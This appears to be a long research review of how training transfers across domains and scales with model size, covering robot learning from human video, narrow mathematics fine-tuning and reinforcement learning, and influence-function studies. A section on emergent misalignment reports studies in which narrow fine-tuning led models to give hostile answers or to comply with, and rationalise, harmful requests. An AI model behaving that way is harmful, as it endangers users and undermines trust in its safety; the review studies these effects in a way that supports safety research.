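A decisive test would be to train separate models of several sizes on each of two or three unrelated sources, such as genomes, automata and code stripped of English. Within each source, one series should keep the amount of data fixed while model size grows, and another should keep model size fixed while the amount of data grows. Existing studies nearly always change both at once. The largest genome model could have 100 billion parameters and train on Evo2's 9.3 trillion tokens, which would take about $5.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or two and a half times the compute of the largest Evo2 run.

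The test questions should use each specialist's own symbols, as Breslow and colleagues did, and should range from copying to rules that combine several steps. Researchers should invent the rules after collecting the training data. Three comparisons would help interpret the scores: a general language model of the same size, a specialist trained on a shuffled version of the same source, and a simple program that copies examples and edits them at random.

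Each specialist would then train on the same small amount of English. Comparing its score on an ordinary reasoning test with that of a model trained only on that English would reveal abilities the specialist could not express in its own symbols, and show how much English data its earlier training had replaced.

The case for generality would be strong if accuracy on the multi-step rules kept rising with model size for every source, and if the benefit after English training rose too. If larger specialists improved only at copying and lookup, or levelled off as Evo2 did between 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, developers would have good reason to expect a specialist trained on that kind of data to stay narrow as it grows.

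## Experiments that vary the breadth of pretraining

Some researchers who broadened a model's training data without making the model larger report that transfer appeared only past a certain breadth, whereas it grew smoothly in the text-to-Python experiment. The main example comes from robotics, where the source domain is video of people and the target domain is robot movement.

### Teaching robots with videos of people

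Robot training data are expensive because a person usually has to steer the robot through each task. Videos of people are much cheaper, but human hands look and move differently from robot arms. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot model could learn from such videos anyway. Their model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs the robot's next movements.

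People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while repeating four tasks, for 3 to 5 hours per task. Software tracked their hands in 3D, and the researchers converted the tracks into the kind of movement commands π0.5 uses for robot arms. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on an even mix of human video and robot data from the most similar task. They treated the person as one more type of robot and used no special method to align the two kinds of data.

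Each test required something that only the human videos showed. The table compares π0.5 fine-tuned on the robot data alone with π0.5 fine-tuned on the mix. Scores are success rates for the first two tasks, the share of objects placed correctly for the third, and sorting accuracy for the fourth. The last two columns, from the later conference version by Kareer and colleagues, show how often failures occurred before and after adding the videos.

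| Task | Shown only in the videos | Score, robot data only | Score with videos | Reasoning failures | Dexterity failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% | 39% → 6% | 29% → 23% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% | 62% → 23% | 12% → 26% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% | 39% → 13% | 61% → 65% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by color | 57% | 78% | 52% → 50% | 43% → 15% |

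A reasoning failure is when the robot attempts the wrong step or puts an object in the wrong place, and a dexterity failure is when it attempts the right step but fumbles. For three of the four tasks, the videos mostly taught the robot what to do, and it still often fumbled. In the fourth, egg sorting, the robot learned to sort the eggs and also became more careful at placing them.

### Where the gain appears

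To find out what made this transfer possible, Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment from six starting points. The first, at 0 percent, was a general vision-language model with no robot pretraining. The next four had trained on 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the combinations of scene and task in their data for the target types of robot. The sixth had trained on the full π0.5 mixture, which adds data from many other types of robot. From each starting point, they fine-tuned one model with the human videos and one without, and measured the gain from the videos as the difference in their scores.

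The videos did not help at 0 or 25 percent. They clearly helped at 75 and 100 percent, and helped more when the pretraining included other types of robot. On the dresser task, they still did not help at 50 percent and may have done harm. The paper concludes that transfer emerges once diversity passes a "critical threshold".

This experiment varies the diversity of the data, not the number of parameters. Kareer and colleagues sometimes call the levels of diversity "scale", but their results don't show what a larger model would do. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the breadth of the data from the amount. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), Physical Intelligence's own account of the work, attributes the change to both the quantity and the diversity of the robot data. A test of breadth alone would hold the hours of robot data constant and vary only the number of scenes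 and tasks.

### How strong is the evidence for a threshold?

Six widely spaced levels can locate a threshold only roughly. For example, Physical Intelligence reports that, without human videos, broader pretraining stopped improving egg sorting after about 60 percent of the data. But no model was pretrained at a level between 50 and 75 percent, so the 60 percent figure is a guess.

Each result also comes from only 20 to 40 trials. If two models each succeed about a third of the time, the measured difference between them has a standard error of 10 to 15 percentage points. If the true gain on the spice task grew linearly from zero to the observed 39 points, or about 8 points per level, an experiment of this size would still measure no gain or a loss at the 25 percent level about a quarter of the time. Each model would need about 290 trials for a gain of 8 points to equal two standard errors.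 Averaging the four tasks roughly halves the error, but the other tasks gained less, so the expected average gain at the 25 percent level is only about 5 points.

The scoring can also make steady progress look sudden, because the robot gets credit on the spice task only if it places all three bottles. If its chance of placing each bottle is independent of the others, an increase in the success rate from 32 to 71 percent corresponds to an increase from 68 to 89 percent per bottle. A similar improvement from 30 to 50 percent per bottle would raise the success rate only from 3 to 12.5 percent.

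Kareer and colleagues did not fit a curve or test for a threshold, and a smooth rise would probably also explain their results. If the harm on the dresser task is real and not noise, the curve would have to dip before it rises. The experiment is good evidence that broader pretraining makes human video more useful, but only weak evidence that the benefit appears suddenly at a particular breadth.

### Human video without broad robot pretraining

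Other studies have found gains from human video without broad robot pretraining. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes several earlier ones, including EgoMimic, in which two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data gave better results than three hours of robot data. In *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026) nearly doubled performance in unfamiliar surroundings by adding a limited number of human demonstrations to a small robot dataset.

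The training method can decide whether the videos help. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained models on 28 hours of cooking videos and a few robot demonstrations. The models started from scratch except for a pretrained image encoder. With 150 robot demonstrations per task, adding the videos raised the average success rate from 12 to 42 percent. These models processed human and robot movements in separate components. When the same components processed both, as in some leading robot models, the success rate with the same videos was only 17.5 percent. A researcher who tried only the shared design might have concluded that human video is of little use without broad robot pretraining.

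In these experiments, the videos helped less when there was more robot data. The gain from the videos fell from 30 points with 150 demonstrations per task to 12.5 with 500. Li and colleagues added demonstrations of the tested task itself, which can teach the robot much of what it would have learned from the videos. The broader pretraining for π0.5 came from other tasks, so this result doesn't contradict Kareer and colleagues.

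Some apparent thresholds may arise because the training data lacks something that transfer requires. *EgoVerse* (2026), a study across several laboratories, found that more human data improved robot performance only if the training also included aligned data, in which people and robots do the same tasks in similar scenes.

### Varying the amount of human video

Three studies from 2026 held the robot data fixed and varied the amount of human video. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video, with no robot pretraining, then fine-tuned them on at most 100 robot demonstrations per task. Average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 over five levels, without a jump. They also fitted a formula for the error in predicting human hand movements from $D$ hours of video:

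$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

The reported fit has an $R^2$ of 0.9983 but covers only five points. The printed formula gives a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible, so it must contain a misprint. A base-10 logarithm would give plausible values.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) used 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of 7,831 hours of human video. Success rates rose with each increase, and the first 25 percent brought a substantial gain. Each task had only 20 trials, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

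*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on between 1 and 100 percent of about 1,850 hours of human video. The first was a vision-language-action model like π0.5, and the second was a world-action model, which also learns to predict future video. On a real robot's recorded movements, the error in predicting wrist position fell with each increase in video, by 20 percent overall for the first model and 19 percent for the second. Errors in wrist rotation and finger position showed no consistent decline. In a simulated kitchen, the success rate rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent for the first model and from 39.6 to 45.4 percent for the second. With 240 trials per model, each gain is only slightly larger than its standard error.

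None of these studies varied the breadth of robot pretraining, so they can't rule out the threshold that Kareer and colleagues propose. A gain could grow smoothly with the amount of human video and still appear only in models with broad pretraining. But the models of Zheng and colleagues had no robot pretraining, and those of Yuan and colleagues had only about 350 hours of robot data from two sources. If broad pretraining is required, broad human video may be able to provide it. The video used by Zheng and colleagues covered 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks.

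Yuan and colleagues also tried to separate breadth from amount. Human video from a single source gave 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist-position error of a similar amount from several sources. But they note that the two conditions also differed in robot supervision, so breadth may not explain the whole difference.

Breadth may also explain why human video can be better than robot data for pretraining. *HumanScale* (2026) compared 5,000 hours of each and found that models pretrained on human video generalized better. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) compared them at 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 hours, using more diverse human video at larger amounts. Human video gave better results in all three test settings from 500 hours upward. If robot data were better at 100 hours in any setting, the change could be explained by two smooth performance curves crossing, without a threshold in either.

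These experiments provide little evidence about model size. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the 4-billion-parameter vision-language model in their robot model with an 8-billion-parameter one, the benefit of human video stayed about the same. Their world-action model benefited less from human video when they replaced its 14-billion-parameter video model with a 5-billion-parameter one. However, the two video models are also different versions, so size may not explain the difference.

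### Worked examples from other domains

*Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that worked examples from one reasoning test can help or harm a language model on another, depending on the model's size. The study put the examples in the prompt, with logic puzzles before school mathematics problems, for instance. Across 25 pairs of source and target tests, the examples often harmed models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and usually helped models with 12 to 32 billion, compared with prompts that contained no examples. Liu and colleagues call the point between these two size ranges an "example absorption threshold".

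Model size varies here, but the two groups combine different model families. Google's Gemma 3 family allows a closer comparison. This table summarizes the reported results for examples chosen by similarity of meaning.

| Gemma 3 model | Pairs in which the examples did harm | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 13 of 25 | −0.2 points |
| 12 billion | 10 of 25 | +1.3 points |
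| 27 billion | 5 of 25 | +3.1 points |

The benefit grows steadily with model size, with no jump between 4 and 12 billion parameters. The average changes from negative to positive between those sizes, which could look like a threshold to someone who recorded only whether the examples helped. This apparent threshold is also not at a consistent size within the study. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of examples, the 27-billion-parameter model improved with more of them, but the 12-billion-parameter model was unstable, like the smallest one.

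As with human video, the results depend on the method. Examples from the ProntoQA test lowered the smallest Gemma model's accuracy on a logical deduction test by 19.7 points when researchers chose them by keyword search, but raised it by 2 points when they chose them by meaning. Five of the six tests involve logical reasoning, so these results may not extend to more distant domains.

### Would thresholds make spillover harder to foresee?

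A true threshold would make forecasting much harder, because measurements below it would all show zero transfer, and a curve fitted to them would predict zero for a broader or larger model too. A developer could test a series of specialist models, find no spillover, and then unexpectedly find it in the next one.

These studies provide little evidence of such thresholds. When a gain seems sudden only because the scoring is coarse or there are too few trials, finer measurements would help, such as the success rate for each bottle or the error in predicted movements. Even a real change from harm to benefit can be predictable if the underlying curve is smooth, as it was for joint training on speech and text.

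The effects of changes in method are harder to predict. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn a new task from a single robot demonstration plus human demonstrations. Models failed without either large-scale human pretraining or a short stage of aligned training, which used about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. With both, the robot folded a shirt successfully 88 percent of the time. Extrapolating from models without the aligned stage would not have predicted this result, even if the researchers had tested many more model sizes and amounts of data.

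On egg sorting, Kareer and colleagues also found that broadening pretraining beyond the 50 percent level did not improve the model fine-tuned without human videos, but greatly increased the gain from adding those videos. An evaluator who wants early warning of spillover would therefore need to fine-tune the specialist briefly on the target domain, using the best available method, and track how much it improves.

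## Narrow fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that change behaviour elsewhere

Developers often train a broadly pretrained model further on one narrow task, such as solving mathematics problems, and this can raise or lower its scores on other tasks. The pretraining data usually includes material about those other tasks, so a gain doesn't show what a model trained only on the narrow task would learn about them. These experiments still test whether narrow training affects other tasks, and several include models of more than one size.

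Many of them use reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead learns to predict worked solutions from another source, often a stronger model.

### Does mathematics training help with other tasks?

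Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement, and the other learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model. The table gives average scores in percent.

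| Tests | Before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (four tests) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning, without the planning test | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement learning model on other reasoning, but the model's four scores average 51.0. The third row, which is not in the paper, leaves out a multiple-choice planning test on which the original model scored only 10.7 percent and both trained versions scored over 65. That low score suggests the original model often failed to answer in the required form. Without this test, supervised training on mathematics hardly helped with other reasoning, while reinforcement learning still added almost 10 points.

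After supervised training, the model also lost more than half its score on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Supervised training changed the model's writing much more than reinforcement learning did. When the prompt asked for a resignation email, the supervised version's choice of words differed noticeably from the original model's at 158 tokens, compared with 14 for the reinforcement version. Many of the 158 were deliberating words like "Wait" and "Alternatively".

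Later studies found that transfer from supervised training depends on how researchers do the training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak transfer by training the same 14-billion-parameter model once through about 20,000 worked solutions. When they trained for eight passes, scores on several other tests fell at first but then rose above their starting level. Coding scores rose from 37.5 to 55.1 percent, and graduate-level science scores from 44.1 to 63.3 percent. Huan and colleagues had stopped after one and a half passes.

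Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out another imbalance. Reinforcement learning in their set-up used eight attempts per problem, but supervised training used only one solution. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a total of 138,000 attempts with each method, supervised training transferred about as well as reinforcement learning, and better with the best mixture of data. However, 90 percent of that mixture came from the model they had already trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a model can learn the useful changes by imitation, but not that supervised training would have found them on its own. In models that read images as well as text, *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that neither method was clearly better.

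The two studies that looked at model size disagree. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 released models, using an index that divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. For three reinforcement-trained models from one project, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the index for other reasoning was 94, 10 and 60 percent, with no consistent trend by size. However, the index is unreliable when the mathematics gain is small. One of their own supervised models scored 742 percent mainly because it improved little in mathematics and did well on the planning test.

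Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same data and found that transfer clearly grew with model size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, and the larger models gained progressively more. The average gain on coding, science and general knowledge was 8 points at 8 billion parameters and 16 at 14 billion. The mathematics gain also grew, from 25 points to 34, so the other subjects gained about a third as much as mathematics in the 8-billion model and about half as much in the 14-billion model. Transfer therefore grew both in points and relative to the mathematics gain, although two sizes from one family are not enough for a scaling law.

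### One domain at a time

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built Guru, a set of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain, then tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables improved mainly after training on the same domain. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which probably included far more mathematics, code and science.

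The pattern was very similar at both model sizes. But the published comparison rescales each test's scores separately, so it shows which training data worked best at each size but not whether the larger model gained more. The researchers also picked the checkpoint with the best average over the test tasks, which probably makes transfer look somewhat stronger than if they had chosen it using the training domain alone.

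Training the 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems instead of unfiltered ones raised its score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, from 15.8 to 21.7 percent, but lowered its score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 82.3 to 73.1 percent. The difference was small on harder coding problems.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar division in a 4-billion-parameter model. Training on any of four domains raised the model's score on a standard set of competition mathematics problems by about 20 points, but its logic and puzzle scores depended mostly on training on logic and puzzles.

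*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports less favorable results from comparing 18 released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains used for training and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. In the study's own runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on mathematics helped with code, but training on either subject did not help with law, medicine or finance. These results may differ from those of Huan and colleagues partly because the 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason at length from a stronger model, which left less for further training to improve. The choice of tests also matters, because the other two studies included few questions like those in law or finance.

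Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models do not generalize better, but the effect of size varied between the model families they compared. One family trained on code lost 23 points outside its domain at 7 billion parameters and gained 24 at 14 billion. A family trained on mathematics gained 8 points at 7 billion and nothing at 32 billion. An average over a handful of such families provides little evidence about the effect of size. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), a study of mathematics training, also reports negligible transfer to other domains.

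### Games and puzzles that raise mathematics scores

Mathematics and code share a lot of notation and method. Games are a harder test of transfer because they contain few of the facts or formulas that appear in a mathematics exam.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. They then gave the models eight tests, six of them in mathematics. Ren and colleagues instead used supervised training on 20,000 worked solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an image-reading model on the arcade game Snake and on judging how far an object has turned.

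| Training | Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three games, self-play | Average of eight tests | 34.0 → 44.5 (4 billion) | 39.5 → 49.6 (8 billion) |
| Countdown | AIME 2024 | 12.0 → 26.0 (8 billion) | 14.7 → 41.7 (14 billion) |
| Snake and rotation | Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 → 50.6 (7 billion) | Not tested |

Self-play removed about a sixth of the remaining errors in both models, so its gain did not grow with size. The gain from Countdown nearly doubled between 8 and 14 billion parameters, but an older 20-billion-parameter model from another family improved only from 1.7 to 2.3 percent with the same puzzles. Ren and colleagues suggest that models learn general procedures from the puzzles, such as checking a result and backtracking, and that these help only when a model already has enough mathematical knowledge to apply them.

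Some of the gains come only partly from the games. Self-play added just 2.0 points to an instruction-tuned version of Llama and 1.4 points to a model that already reasoned at length. Ordinary post-training may therefore provide much of what self-play gave the other models. In the Snake experiment, the prompts included hints, such as to calculate the distance to each apple. Training on Snake alone raised the mathematics average by 1.7 points with these hints and by only 0.3 without them, although other visual tests improved a lot either way.

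*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a model trained on games improved by 21.8 percent at algebra, even though it stopped improving at the games early in training. The algebra gain is very unlikely to have come from skill at the games, since the model never learned it.

### Is there a scaling law for these gains?

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to a scaling law. It tracked test scores during reinforcement learning on mathematics, or on mathematics and code, and fitted the scores from the first 200 training steps to the computing time used. Training then continued to step 350, at nearly twice the computing time, to check the predictions.

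The paper compares two formulas for predicting scores. In one, the score rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. The other is an S-shaped curve that flattens towards a ceiling. Both fit the first 200 steps about equally well, but the formula without a ceiling increasingly overestimated later scores. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning, the domains that matter for spillover.

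This law describes how a given model's scores change as training continues, so it cannot predict whether a model ten times larger would transfer more. None of the studies cited here fits a law relating cross-domain gains from reinforcement learning to model size.

### Creating abilities or bringing them out

The main objection to calling any of these gains transfer is that the model may have already learned the abilities in pretraining. Narrow training would then only make it use them more often, or teach it to write out its reasoning and state an answer in the expected form.

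The usual training method gives some support to this view. It scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. If all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning can thus strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. The model could still gain new abilities, because success on easier problems may help it start solving harder ones, and it may combine familiar steps in ways it would almost never have tried before.

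Researchers often test the objection by giving the original model many attempts at each problem, as in the Python test for talkie, so that even rare successes show up. If the original model catches up with the trained one as the number of attempts grows, training has mostly made existing solutions more reliable.

Cheng and colleagues ran this test on models trained on the whole Guru set. On AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the original 32-billion-parameter model never did within the range tested. On newly generated logic puzzles, the trained models kept an advantage at both sizes. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can create abilities, perhaps more easily in larger models. But Guru includes mathematics problems and puzzles of the same type, so the results are not evidence that those abilities transfer. The results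 also changed with the settings that control how varied the attempts are.

In the single-domain runs, the subjects that improved after training on something else were the ones that pretraining had probably covered well. This fits the idea that most cross-domain gains come from bringing out abilities the model already has. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a pretrained model's size, training data and loss predict how much reinforcement learning will improve it. That result fits too, but it could also arise because better pretrained models learn new things faster.

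Several controls could help to separate the two explanations:

- **Meaningless rewards.** Cheng and colleagues cite earlier findings that random or even wrong rewards can raise mathematics scores, especially in Qwen models, which most of these studies use. In the Snake experiment, random labels left the average on visual tests at 49.4 percent, barely above the original 49.1, while correct labels raised it to 62.3. The content of the feedback therefore mattered there, although learning the game could still have brought out abilities the model already had.
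- **Training on other domains from the same starting point.** *GlyphBench* (2026) trains copies of one model on games, mathematics or code and gives them identical reasoning problems. If all three kinds of training produced similar gains, the games would have taught nothing special.
- **Training on the answer format alone.** Some pretrained models score far below chance on multiple-choice tests. One of the supervised models trained by Hou and colleagues got 1.1 percent on such a test, so part of any measured gain or loss may come from how a model presents its answers.
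- **Removing the target from pretraining.** Researchers could pretrain models without a domain, as in the chess experiments without checks, then apply reinforcement learning to a different domain. An improvement on the missing domain would be hard to explain as recall.

None of the reinforcement-learning studies described here used the last control, which would be the most informative, especially at several model sizes. If narrow training mainly brings out abilities learned in broad pretraining, we can infer little from their results about a specialist trained from scratch on one domain, because it would have no such abilities to bring out.

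### Emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves without making it more capable. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws and found that the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

When narrow training changes a model's behaviour elsewhere, it changes what the model is likely to do, whereas transfer of ability changes what it can do. A model that recommends a dangerous investment after fine-tuning could have written the same sentence before, but was much less likely to. Researchers therefore measure the effect by rating how harmful a model's answers are, not by counting how many are correct. If the effect grew with model size, that would not show that spillover of ability grows too.

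*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on insecure code and found that larger ones became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the change in alignment score. Most of this trend comes from models above 200 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, changed the most, followed by GPT-4o and the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1. The evidence for the trend is limited, because two of these three are versions of one model and OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's size at release. The smallest models barely changed, and one with 20 billion parameters became slightly better aligned.

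The same paper summarizes two earlier studies. Dickson and colleagues found no significant relation between misalignment and model size from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on medical data and found misalignment in about 42 percent of cases for a 32-billion-parameter model, but in only 0 to 9 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* takes this as support for a minimum size below which the effect hardly appears. But that size seems to depend on the training data, since insecure code had little effect on models in the size range where medical data had a large one.

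Larger models might also become more misaligned because they learn the narrow task more thoroughly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment usually increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell, for example in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice. If larger models reach a lower loss in the same number of steps, they would appear more misaligned at equal steps even if size had no effect at equal loss. Comparing models of different sizes at the same training loss, as Marosi and Antal did for chess, would separate the effect of size from the effect of lower loss.

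Training data can make a model less safe even when it contains no bad advice. Ren and colleagues found that their models complied with more harmful requests after training on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. The increase was much smaller when the exploratory reasoning was cut from the solutions. The models trained on the long solutions often justified complying, for instance by concluding that a request was for educational purposes. They did this in 67 percent of responses, compared with 31 percent after training on the shortened solutions and 6 percent before training.

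*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found a steadier relation with size in a different set-up, where models were trained repeatedly on their own answers to harmful requests. Harmful compliance rose more with each step up in model size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the increase reached about 65 percent in the largest model. However, smaller models complied more often to begin with, which left them less room to get worse.

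## Explanations of why transfer might grow with model size

The experiments described so far measure transfer but don't show why it might grow with model size. The reason matters for forecasting, because a trend found in general models will extend to specialized models only if its cause is also present in them. One explanation is that larger models learn more abstract features, which several domains can share. The main alternative is that larger models merely have enough capacity to keep domains from interfering with each other.

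### Influence functions and translated questions

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for signs of abstraction by asking which training passages lie behind a model's answers. They used influence functions, the method mentioned earlier for tracing outputs to training documents, to estimate how one more copy of a passage would change an answer's probability. Retraining the model for every passage would cost far too much, so the method works from the trained model:

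$$\text{influence} = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the passage and $f$ is the log-probability of the answer. Training on the passage moves the parameters in the direction $-\nabla L$, and moving them in the direction $\nabla f$ makes the answer more likely, so influence is high when the two directions agree. The matrix $H^{-1}$ gives less weight to movements that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. A score of 1 means that the extra passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, so most answers depended on a great many passages.

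To study transfer between languages, Grosse and colleagues used two English prompts with their answers, including one in which a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down. They found the ten English passages with the most influence on each answer in models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They then translated the prompts and answers into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same English passages on the translated answers. This influence was almost zero in the smallest model and increased gradually with model size.

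Two prompts with ten passages each are too few to estimate a growth rate. The selection of passages also put the smallest model at a disadvantage. Its top passages for the shutdown prompt shared words like "continue" and "existing" with the English text, and translation removes those words. Other English passages might have influenced its Korean answer, but the test didn't include a search for them.

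In a mathematics example from the same study, the prompt was a school problem about selling hair clips. A top passage for the smallest model came from a court case about the clips that hold an elevator, while one for the largest model worked through a calculation of averages. In a programming example, the prompt was a search algorithm with disguised variable names, and a top passage for the largest model was the same algorithm in another programming language. The contrast was weaker for simple facts, where even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer. Grosse and colleagues chose some of these passages from further down the rankings to illustrate a point, so the examples don't measure how common the pattern is.

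### Later attribution studies

Several of the later attribution studies cited here extend the method to other domains, but none repeats the Korean and Turkish test. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters trained on the same data. It ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems.

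For 20 problems about the slope of a line, at least one document showing how to calculate a slope, either in code or in mathematical notation, was among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the problems in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. The larger model also drew on fewer of these documents, 8 compared with 18, and used them for more problems. It seems to have learned a reusable procedure partly from code, which would be transfer from code to mathematics. But a document's influence on one type of problem usually didn't predict its influence on another type, so the result supports the sharing of particular procedures rather than a general ability to reason.

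*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and also found influence between math and code. Hard examples from both subjects had the most influence on math reasoning, while easy coding tasks had the most influence on code reasoning.

One result seems to conflict with the idea that larger models generalize differently. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets. The datasets that gave a small model a low loss on a test usually did the same for the largest model, even when the small one had used 175 times less compute. All these models are smaller than the smallest one in the translation test, so the experiment could not show a change at larger sizes. A high correlation also shows only that the datasets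 keep roughly the same order. If every dataset helped the large model twice as much as the small one, transfer would have grown and the correlation would still be perfect.

Influence scores are uncertain. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed all the training sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact, then retrained the model to confirm that it had learned the pattern or fact from them. They then checked whether influence functions would have picked out the removed sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but many did not contain the pattern or support the fact, and the results varied with model scale and the version of influence functions used.

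Influence functions are also limited as a way to explain transfer. They estimate the effect of a small change to a model that has already finished training, and Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss large reorganizations of a model's internals during training. Shared features may form through such reorganizations.

### Evidence for shared representations

A model turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, that its later layers use. If the French and English words for "small" have similar representations, what the model learns to do with one may also work for the other. This could explain why English passages influence answers in Korean.

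Anthropic looked for such sharing by asking its Claude models for the opposite of "small" in several languages. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that the same internal features for smallness and for opposites became active in each language, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that languages converge on a shared space in the middle layers whether or not English dominated the training data. Grosse and colleagues had also found the most abstract patterns of influence in the middle layers.

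Shared features help more with some tasks than with others. *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025) fine-tuned models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and tested them in languages absent from the fine-tuning data. In mathematics and instruction-following, the smaller model did worse in those languages than in the ones it was fine-tuned on, while the larger model did about equally well in both. In summarization, the gap was similarly large for both models.

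### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a much broader claim. They propose that models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, converge on the same statistical model of reality as they scale. They give three reasons why scale should have this effect:

- Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few.
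- Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation.
- Neural networks favor simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly.

They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealized world. Certain models learn to make the similarity of two observations, $a$ and $b$, match how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

$$K(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

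If an image and a sentence each record an event without losing information, these statistics are the same for both, so the representations agree. Real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph. Huh and colleagues found better agreement when the captions were more detailed, as one would expect from this argument.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence uses 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten images that a vision model represented most similarly and the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly, then counted how many items were on both lists. The overlap was larger for better language models. But the highest overlap was about 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten, compared with 0.01 for random lists. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement.

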